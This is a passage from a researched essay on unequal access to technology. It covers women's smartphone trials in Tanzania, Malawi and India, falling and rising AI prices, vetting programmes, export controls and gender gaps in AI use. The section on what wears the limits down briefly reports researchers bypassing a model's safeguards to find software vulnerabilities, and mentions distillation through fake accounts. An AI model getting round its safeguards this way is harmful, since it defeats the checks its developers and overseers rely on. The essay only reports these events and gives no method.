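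At the end of the thirteen months, only 34 percent of the women in the smartphone group still had their handsets. The 20 percent gain is an average for the whole group, including women who had lost their phones, so the gain from a phone that stayed in use may have been larger. *An Experimental Analysis of the Economic Impact of Women's Smartphone Ownership* (2021), the registration of the later Malawi trial by Bhattacharya and colleagues, reports that the gains in Tanzania were largest where the woman kept control of the handset and the rest of the household used it too. Control wasn't assigned at random, so it may not have caused the larger gains. Caribou notes that women who could read well were more likely to keep their phones, and such women might have done better anyway.

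The Malawi trial was designed to directly change who controlled the phone. *Smartphone Ownership, Economic Empowerment and Women's Property Rights* (Roessler, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes how 1,500 married women in Blantyre who had no phone of their own were randomly assigned to four groups. One group got nothing, and another got about $70 in cash, the price of an entry-level smartphone. The other two got a smartphone, a certificate of ownership and a lesson covering calls, mobile money (payments sent by phone) and WhatsApp. Women in one of these two groups came to the lesson without their husbands, while in the other the husbands had to come too, and the trainers asked them to agree in front of other couples that the phone belonged to their wives.

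| Group | Women | Had a phone with them after nine months | Gap in digital skills between wife and husband after 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 11% | (baseline for comparison) |
| Cash | 400 | 18% | Wider |
| Smartphone, trained without husband | 400 | 62% | Narrower |
| Smartphone, trained with husband | 400 | 58% | About the same |

*Closing the Mobile Gender Gap*, the researchers' own summary, published by the BRAC Institute of Governance and Development (BIGD), gives the results after 32 months. Women in the two smartphone groups scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on an index of digital capabilities than women who got nothing, and 0.40 higher than women who got cash. The index covers how often they called, texted, went online and used a phone to earn money. On a similar index for mobile money, they scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the group that got nothing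 and 0.24 higher than the cash group.

Much of this evidence is self-reported, but the researchers also tested the women's behaviour. After nine months, they offered each woman a choice between 1,500 kwacha in cash and 3,000 kwacha in mobile money. Women in the smartphone groups were 27 to 32 percentage points more likely than the others to take the larger sum in their own account. Women who had received cash were no more likely to do so than those who had received nothing.

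Everyone who got a smartphone also got training, so these gains reflect both, and the trial can't show how much a phone alone would have done. Comparing the two smartphone groups does isolate the effect of the husband's presence at the training. Women in the two groups kept their phones about equally often, and those trained with their husbands ended up with the most say over the phone. But those trained without their husbands learned more, contrary to the researchers' prediction that women would gain most when their husbands attended. BIGD suggests that they felt freer to experiment without a husband present whom everyone regarded as the expert. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

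Women in the cash group had enough money for the same smartphone, but few bought a phone. Most spent the money on food or on stock for a small business, and after nine months their economic gains were more consistent than those of the smartphone groups. The Nation, a Malawian newspaper, also reported that the cash group saw the strongest economic effects, although BIGD mentions a significant economic uplift for that group only in the first year. Most of these women had better uses for $70 than a smartphone, but they might still have bought one at $20, so the result doesn't show that price was irrelevant. It does suggest that some poor women who stay offline are making a sensible choice, rather than just failing to see what the internet could do for them.

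### Who controls the phone

In all three countries, giving a woman a phone did not ensure that she kept it. Control of the device means deciding when she can use it, what for, and whether she keeps it. That control depends on her family's permission, which they can withdraw at any time. Makoye (2015), in *How mobile phones are closing the gender gap in Tanzania*, quotes Roessler on the male "phone gatekeepers" who decide whether women need phones at all.

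A lower price doesn't necessarily give a woman control of a phone. The phones in Chhattisgarh were free, but smartphones were still scarce at home, since fewer than half of the households near the capital had owned one before. If a wife kept the phone, her husband went without it, which could lead to an argument. By 2023 phones were far more common, yet about a third of the women in places without the programme still needed permission to use one, and only about half used one outside the house.

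Control of a phone is also not a matter of skill, because a woman who can use one well may still have to hand it over. But the two affect each other. If a family gives its only smartphone to whoever seems likely to make the most use of it, a woman who has learned to use it is more likely to get it. Inclusion Economics reports that the Indian training also made women more likely to own a phone years later. Some of the training's effect may therefore have come from women keeping phones they would otherwise have lost, or from families being more willing to buy them another. The trial can't separate this from the direct effect of knowing how to use a phone.

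The Chhattisgarh survey recorded who owned the phone but not how they came to own it, so it doesn't show how many women gave up their phones unwillingly. Smartphone ownership among husbands rose by 17 percentage points, less than half the share of women who gave up theirs, so some of the phones probably went to other relatives or became shared. Some women may have been glad to let a husband use the phone for work or a daughter use it for school.

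In Malawi, control seems to have mattered less than the quality of the phones. A later summary of *Smartphone Ownership, Economic Empowerment and Women's Property Rights* reports that only 27 percent of the women still had the original smartphone after 32 months, mainly because of battery failure, water damage or breakage. Another 20 percent had replaced it with a simpler phone, and the rest had none. For these women price was a barrier again, which fits van Dijk's point that people have to keep renewing their access. An entry-level smartphone can cost a poor household in Malawi more than a month's income, so many families could not have replaced one for either spouse. In Chhattisgarh, most families owned a smartphone by 2023, but it usually didn't belong to the woman.

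## What has become cheaper in AI and what has not

For phones, price mostly meant the cost of a handset and some data. AI has at least three prices. The price of a fixed capability is the cost of reaching a set level of performance with whichever model does it most cheaply at the time. The price of the frontier is the cost of running the best model available. The price of a finished task is the full cost of getting a usable result, including failed attempts and the time spent checking. The price of a fixed capability has fallen very fast, but the price of the frontier seems to have risen.

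### The price of a fixed capability

AI companies charge software developers by the token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the token price of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks (standard tests) had fallen. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and got 33 percent of these questions right. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 got 53 percent right at $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

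A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it uses many tokens, as reasoning models do when they write out long intermediate steps before answering. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used by the lowest price any provider charged, which they took from archived copies of a price-comparison site for April 2024 to November 2025. To estimate the yearly change in cost at a constant score, they regressed the logarithm of cost on the model's score and the date. Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

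| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a constant score | 90% confidence interval | Same estimate with all models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| Software engineering | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The estimate for software engineering is the weakest, because it rests on 13 data points and its interval includes factors below 1, which would mean that prices rose. That's unfortunate, because software engineering is the closest of the three to paid work.

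Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate differs from Epoch AI's because they counted all the tokens used, started in 2024 and so missed some unusually rapid early falls, and included many more models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes that the 2025 figures are not ideal evidence, partly because they leave out reasoning models, and also estimates that costs fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. The rate depends on the level of performance. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. Abilities that are already cheap may have less room to get cheaper.

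To find the causes, they looked separately at open-weight models. Any company with the hardware can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, which lowers prices by a factor of about 1.4 a year, they attributed the remaining fall, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms, including better training data and the training of small models to imitate large ones. On the science questions, the yearly 5.3-fold fall in price is roughly the product of 3.2 from algorithms, 1.4 from hardware and 1.2 from other causes, such as thinner profit margins.

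If these rates continue, a task that costs $100 today and resembles the benchmarks would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two years.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a much slower decline in token prices. They halved every 1.10 years among economy models, 1.55 years among mid-priced models and 3.59 years among flagships, whereas a fivefold yearly fall would mean halving about every five months. But Du groups models by price and market position, not by ability. An economy model costs under $0.50 per million input tokens in any year, but its abilities keep improving. Du notes that Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 per million input tokens in February 2025, did better on most benchmarks than the original GPT-4, which had cost $30. Someone who only needed GPT-4's abilities therefore saw the price fall 300-fold in under two years, but Du's trends leave out most of that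 fall because the buyer has moved from one tier to another.

Du's sample also has only 60 prices, and the tiers are not strict, since the mid-priced series includes GPT-4 at $30. Among flagships, the date explains only 3 percent of the variation in price. The study is more useful as evidence that companies kept charging high prices for their newest models while older abilities became cheap.

### The price of the frontier

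Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model had the best score at the time. It rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, though each trend is based on only five to seven models. At those rates, a buyer who paid $100 for the best available result one year would pay $300 to $1,800 for the best available result the next.

This can be true even as token prices fall, if better results take many more tokens. In their example, token prices fall tenfold but a 1 percent improvement in the score takes a hundred times as many tokens, so the best result costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case from 2024, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cost about $3,000 per task on a set of abstract puzzles.

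Progress depends more on higher spending in some subjects than in others. On the science questions, scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant, so someone who wanted the best answers had to keep paying more. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the benchmark could match what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier, so a student on a small budget could soon get results that had recently required a more expensive model.

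Part of the high price may also be profit. Du found that, over four quarters, reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. The ratio fell from 83 in the third quarter of 2024 to 0.5 in early 2025 because the Chinese company DeepSeek sold its reasoning model R1 for $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du concludes that the premium came from market power rather than cost. The ratio rose again to 23 when OpenAI released o3, so competition lowered the price of one generation of reasoning models but did not keep the next one cheap.

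### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how old capabilities can get cheaper while the leaders keep their lead. It describes developers who train their own AI models, using the formula *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, *p* is the performance of the resulting AI model, and *f* describes how efficiently money turns into performance. Better chips provide more computation per dollar and better algorithms get more performance from each computation, so *f* rises over time. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

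A rise in *f* has two effects. The access effect is that a given *p* requires a smaller *i*, so more people can afford to reach it. The performance effect is that a given *i* yields a higher *p*, which benefits the richest developer too.

To see how the effects combine, suppose that performance is the base-10 logarithm of the product of spending and efficiency. A tenfold increase in either then adds one point. Suppose also that some useful ability requires a score of 8.

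| Efficiency compared with the start | Leader spending $100 million | Company spending $1 million | Individual spending $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 10,000 times | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The leader has the ability from the start, the company gets it once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, and the individual gets it last. By then the leader has reached 12, still two points ahead of the company and four ahead of the individual, and can presumably do things that nobody else can.

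The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Suppose that performance above 10 adds nothing useful. The leader reaches 10 when efficiency has risen 100-fold and gains nothing after that. The company reaches 10 when efficiency has risen 10,000-fold, and the individual when it has risen a millionfold. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters. A ceiling can also come from how the technology is used. An app that responds to a fixed set of spoken commands gains nothing from recognizing rarer words.

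Even then, the early leader may stay dominant because customers find it hard to switch. In direct contests, such as trading or a lawsuit, a small advantage can also be worth a lot. The example also leaves out that leaders have widened the gap by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leading companies have also stopped publishing many of their improvements in algorithms, so competitors don't benefit from every rise in *f*.

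Both effects also apply to the price of using a model. If *i* is what a user spends on a task, the access effect is the falling price of a fixed capability, and the performance effect is the better results that the same subscription buys each year. But the gap between rich and poor should be much smaller among users than among developers. Someone with $20 can't train a frontier model, but they can rent one because its developer spreads the cost of training over millions of customers. Pilz and colleagues treat paid access separately, along with the release of open weights, which lets other people avoid the cost of training. Paid access also requires the developer's permission, which a lower price does not guarantee.

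The advantage rich users keep depends on how much extra spending improves results. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps), notes that comparing agents at one fixed level of spending works well if their scores soon level off, but less well if scores keep rising at high spending. If they do keep rising, a company that can spend $1,000 on a problem will get more out of the same model than a student who can spend $1, although both have access to it.

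### Whether running costs are a lasting burden

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks progress will increasingly depend on this kind of spending. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he studied OpenAI's results for reasoning models, which companies train partly by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. He estimated that increasing this training 10,000-fold improves results only as much as giving the model 100 times as much computation when it answers. Companies can't keep multiplying their training by such factors, so he expects most further gains from this method to come from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning makes each use more expensive, whereas a company pays for training only once, however many users it has. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that the cost per use now has to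 grow exponentially to keep progress on trend.

Epoch AI agreed that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but doubted that the burden would last, because the cost of any given result soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. Suppose it cost $50,000 to copy the web interface of a complex economic model with the first AI able to do it. At the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, the cost would fall to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

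Epoch AI also questioned the 10,000-fold estimate, which Ord based largely on the slopes of a few published curves with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Better training methods may have made those slopes steeper since. But Epoch AI acknowledged that its own trend could slow down. Models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar situations. A cheap model may therefore be less useful for real work than its score suggests.

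Much of the disagreement comes from considering different buyers. Epoch AI is right that a high price should be temporary for a firm that processes the same kind of invoices every month. Ord's concern applies to people who always need the newest capability, such as a security team whose attackers also upgrade. They will face a high price with each new generation, even after last year's model becomes cheap.

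### What a finished task costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord also compared the cost of agents with that of human workers. He used a chart from METR, which rates agents by the length of software task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. He divided the cost of reaching a given length by that length to get an hourly rate, which can be compared with about $120 an hour for a software engineer.

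At their cheapest, the agents on the chart cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, but they cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half. In December 2025, Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

The high figures are probably overestimates. Ord warned that the prices for the OpenAI models were estimates based on an older, expensive model, and that he had looked at only a few agents. The costs on the chart are also spending limits that apply to every task, and a limit high enough for an agent to reach its best rating has to cover the longest tasks it ever completes. Dividing that limit by the shorter length of task that the agent completes half the time can greatly overstate the cost of a typical success.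 A rising total bill may also just reflect longer tasks. Ord points out that if agents' tasks get three times longer each year and cost three times as much, the price compared with human labour hasn't changed.

These rates exclude the work of checking the results. Suppose an agent charges $5 for each attempt at a job and succeeds half the time, and an engineer paid $120 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each attempt. A good result takes two attempts on average, which cost $10 in fees and $60 in checking. Cutting the agent's fee by 90 percent would lower the total only from $70 to $61, while halving the checking time at the original fee would lower it to $40. Once the model is this cheap, most of the cost is the time of someone who can tell a good result from a bad one, so further price cuts save little.

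### Prices and free offers in 2026

In March 2026, Du collected the prices of 318 models, which ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens, with a median of $0.27. At $0.10 per million tokens, having a model read a 100-page document costs a fraction of a cent. Price now hardly matters for short questions to an ordinary model, at least for anyone who already has a suitable device and connection. It still matters for long agent tasks on the most expensive models.

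Many of the cheaper models on the market are open-weight. As of November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models mostly offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models scored highest. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It described models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, which is optimistic because a computer with a powerful graphics card costs many times as much as the entry-level phones that many women without mobile internet can't afford. Even if the lag in months stays the same, the gap in ability can grow, because a year-old model is further behind when the frontier moves faster.

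Most individuals pay for AI by subscription rather than by the token, and companies have cut subscription prices sharply to attract users. India is the largest example. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) reports that OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Go, a low-priced plan, began there on 4 November 2025 and renews at 399 rupees a month (about $4.50) unless the user cancels. Google also has a free plan for customers of Jio, a mobile operator. Mobile data stayed cheap after Jio's own free months ended, whereas ChatGPT Go users go from paying nothing to paying every month. However, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some subscribers were offered three months at 99 rupees a month after they tried to cancel, complained about the price and named Google's Gemini as their alternative.

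These offers are close to a price cut on an unchanged product, so if few people accept them, something other than the subscription price is stopping the rest.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that US federal, state, local and tribal governments would pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user a month, and half the usual price for what they use (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same terms for California's agencies in December. Agencies can now add accounts for free, but they still pay for the usage when an AI agent works for hours. OpenAI also gives veterans and departing service members a free year of ChatGPT Plus, a more expensive plan than Go (*ChatGPT Plus for veterans and servicemembers*, 2026).

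South Korea plans to go further with a government-led chatbot that helps people with taxes and other public services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). Kim (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, reports that it will be free for 51 million people, have no usage limits and run on Korean models. Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, reports that the government's call for bids required 50 percent domestic models and that the scheme runs through 2030. The scheme will last much longer than a free year from a company, and people won't have to save their questions for important matters. But it guarantees a free chatbot rather than access to the best model, so its value in 2030 will depend on how well its models keep up.

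### How this differs from phones

People buy a phone once and can use it for years. The 4G phone that Jio sells for 699 rupees costs less than two months of a ChatGPT Go subscription, and a year of the subscription costs almost as much as seven phones. A household with an irregular income might manage the single payment but not the monthly one. Free chatbots avoid this problem, as do open-weight models for people who already own a powerful computer.

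A basic phone also keeps most of its value when better ones appear. An old handset makes calls just as well after the neighbours buy smartphones, and it becomes more useful as more people get phones. Old handsets do eventually stop working with newer apps and networks, but AI advances much faster, and last year's model can lose value even though it works as well as it ever did. For example, a job applicant's letter that was impressive because a good model helped write it may no longer stand out when all the other applicants use a better one.

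For tasks that gain little from a better model, such as rewording an email or explaining a form, AI is becoming like the basic phone. Cheap models are good enough, and the access effect will bring them to nearly everyone who can get online. In research, security, litigation and other work where further improvement stays valuable, the performance effect keeps those who can spend the most ahead. A count of people with "access to AI" would put a free chatbot and a $1,000 agent run in the same category, so the gap would appear to be closing even if people with larger budgets were pulling further ahead.

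## Limits on access that lower prices do not remove

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers its most capable model in two versions. Anyone can pay for Fable 5.2, which blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 allows more of that work but is available only to users Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens for the restricted version, less than the $10 listed for the previous public version in the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. As with rationed bank loans, the price doesn't reflect how limited access is.

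### Models for nobody, or for a few

If a company keeps a model to itself, no outsider can use it at any price. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing the risk of disinformation and spam, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

In 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, with selected partners through its Project Glasswing programme. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that the programme grew from roughly 50 organizations to about 200, in industries such as healthcare, power and water. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built.

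Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months after the preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The wait was short for most uses, but it continued for hacking and sensitive biology because Fable 5 blocks those uses, which had worried Anthropic.

### Checks on identity and profession

People who need the blocked abilities for their work can apply for them. As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work.

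| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks and the tools for them | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

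An individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a phone with a camera. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates and document recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government.

OpenAI has similar rules. Individuals and organizations can both apply to its cybersecurity programme, but *Trusted Access for Cyber* says approval is not automatic. IT Brief New Zealand reports that from September 2026 individual members had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device or go back to ordinary access. OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, its family of specialized biology models. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription does not give access to them. OpenAI must first approve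 the organization, and the separate plan for academic labs is open only to those at US universities.

Even in an approved company, employees need their employer's permission. Anthropic advises approved organizations to give access only to security staff and others who do security work. OpenAI tells administrators to leave GPT-Rosalind off by default and turn it on for approved users.

An employer can also ban a supplier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as too dangerous for the government's own use. Employees under such a ban may still be able to use the supplier's models at home, but probably not with their work files.

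### Restrictions by country

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department placed both under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order covering every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not immediately and reliably check customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models, including Americans'. Its other models stayed available.

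The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organizations, with the government's approval. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

For almost three weeks, no foreign customer could buy Fable 5 at any price. Anthropic said it had been serving the model to hundreds of millions of people, so this limit was much broader than any of the vetting programmes.

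### Refusals in public models

Most people are more likely to meet a limit when a public model declines a request. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests and send the blocked ones to Opus, a less capable Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced how often this happened by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could then explain a patient's test results, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their research.

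Safety restrictions limit access according to what someone asks rather than who they are. Anthropic decides which requests to block, and deliberately includes some that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It justifies this by saying that good and bad uses can look similar. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

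People can lack permission to use a model even when it would cost them nothing. In August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 places on its subscriptions, with standard use free for a year. But *Expanding support for scientists* notes that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models. They could not use the best public model for research, even though physicists with the same offer could.

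The refusals make little difference to most work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. The gap was larger on a coding test of the previous versions, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. These averages don't show how unevenly the refusals affect users. A programmer who never touches security code may lose nothing, while a security tester whom a bank hires to attack its systems loses abilities the job requires.

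### What wears the limits down

A developer can limit access only to its own models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that Anthropic expects many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

The government imposed the export controls because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic checked, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, suspending Fable 5 could not have kept that particular ability scarce.

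A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all control over its use. Once people have downloaded the model, nobody can recall it, check who is running it or close an account. Pilz and colleagues contrast this with access through a developer's own service, which lets the developer keep moderating use. Epoch AI estimated that open models on consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less, which gives a rough idea of how long a restriction might last. The delay could be longer for dangerous abilities if developers remove them or decide not to publish the models that have them.

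A second route is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model gets some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for all the research behind them. According to Anthropic, distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and can release the resulting model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object, because a distilled model can compete with its own.

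In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on this scale. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that one US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stricter control of accounts could slow the spread considerably if the official is right, but if the other two are, Chinese companies would keep catching up through their own research.

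### The dispute over restriction

Because these limits weaken over time, their value depends on what people do with the delay. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's protection depends on how long a dangerous ability takes to spread after the leading developers discover it. In that time, the leaders can use their own models to build defences. Project Glasswing follows this reasoning by letting partners repair software before attackers have an equally strong model. The argument is weaker for biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that attack may be much easier than defence, so even a year's head start might not produce an adequate defence.

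OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle behind vetting as "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." But a company can verify a passport or a business registration far more easily than an intention. Vetting could therefore approve a state weapons programme with impressive credentials and reject an honest researcher who works alone and has none.

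Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a 2024 letter that open models would spread the benefits of AI to more people and keep power from collecting in a few companies. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models. The DeepLearning.AI article is sceptical of partner-only release for a different reason. It compares Anthropic's warnings about Mythos with OpenAI's about GPT-2, after which people welcomed stronger models and society adjusted to their faults. The article also allows that Anthropic's caution may be justified. The comparison is not very reassuring, because GPT-2 could produce plausible text, while Mythos 5, by Anthropic's account, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

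Zuckerberg's point about who benefits is harder to dismiss. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, lists 15 countries among the new Glasswing partners. Most are rich, with India the main exception, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list may be incomplete. Hospitals and power companies in countries not on the list run much of the same software and face some of the same attackers. They benefit when a partner fixes a widely used program, but those fixes don't help with weaknesses in systems that only they use.

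Researchers without the right institution face a similar problem. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A virologist at a small university in Malawi might meet both conditions for OpenAI's mainline models but could not use the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind. A researcher between jobs would lack the required affiliation. Even Anthropic's free places for scientists require a lead researcher at an academic or nonprofit institution to apply for the lab.

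Companies could reduce this exclusion without publishing their weights. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, and aims to answer within two days. A biology programme could let a respected local body vouch for researchers whose institutions a US company doesn't know. That would take staff and money, and the company would still have a reason to be too strict, because it would be blamed for admitting the wrong person but would lose much less by turning away an honest one.

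Supporters of restriction also disagree about who should decide. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected that the June order rested on a narrow flaw, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases by leading companies. Axios reports that officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Without an agreed procedure, officials could then only accept the company's decision or shut off the model.

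### Where permission is still the binding constraint

Permission is rarely the main limit for someone who wants AI to help with a letter, a school subject or a medical form. Public models can do these things, and someone who is refused can usually get a slightly weaker answer from another model.

Security testers and biologists are often limited by permission rather than price. A tester whose application for access to Mythos 5.2 has failed would gain nothing if the model became free, but would benefit at once from approval at the current price. How much approval would help depends on which other models the person can use. On a test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, which is in a cheaper class, scored 82.6 percent. But Opus was tested with its safeguards off, so a biologist without special access can't count on the same result.

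People in these professions are a small part of the population, so a survey of AI users would barely show their exclusion. Excluding them could still matter a great deal if one of them would have discovered a drug or found a flaw in a hospital's software.

Other users have permission but can lose it. A husband in Chhattisgarh could take back a phone that his wife had been using, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw special access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. In June the government's order took effect as soon as it reached Anthropic, and it applied to customers who had broken no rule. A foreign hospital or ministry that relies on AI every day might therefore reasonably choose a weaker open-weight model that it can keep running on its own computers.

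## Who uses AI when it is cheap or free

Ordinary chatbots are free, and the companies that offer them rarely turn away adults. If only price and company permission kept women from using AI as much as men, women and men should by now use free chatbots about equally. Some recent figures show that they do, but others show women still well behind.

The broadest evidence comes from *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI Over Time* (Cranney, Delecourt and Koning), which draws on 76 sources covering more than 100 countries. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) reports that about 319,000 people took part in the studies that reported on both sexes. Among them, 47.8 percent of the men and 39.3 percent of the women used generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

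The 22 percent in Ethier's title means that men were 22 percent more likely than women to use AI. GSMA calculates the gap in mobile internet use relative to men's rate, and by that method women were 18 percent less likely than men to use AI. The gap narrowed over time but has stalled at around 16 percent since early 2025. Ethier doesn't say whether that figure is also relative to women's rate. If it is, women were about 14 percent less likely than men to use AI. Traffic data for the ten most visited AI tools also showed that women spent less time in them, and that the difference was growing for frontier products.

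### The same offer to women and men

A gap in surveys could still come from unequal access, since women in many countries own fewer phones and have less money. An earlier paper from the same research group tested this by making women and men the same offer in two field experiments in Kenya, which the essay *Are women missing out on AI* describes. In one, the researchers gave 640 small business owners access to an AI business mentor on WhatsApp, and women were 14 percent less likely than men to ask it for advice. In the other, they offered ChatGPT to 17,541 Facebook users, and women were 12 percent less likely to use it. Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, gives a later figure of 13.1 percent for the second experiment. These gaps are relative, so a 12 percent gap means that if equal numbers of women and men were offered ChatGPT, about 88 women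 would use it for every 100 men who did.

The people in these experiments already used WhatsApp or Facebook, so they had some access to a phone and could presumably use a chat app. The price of a handset and a lack of basic skill are therefore less likely to explain the difference.

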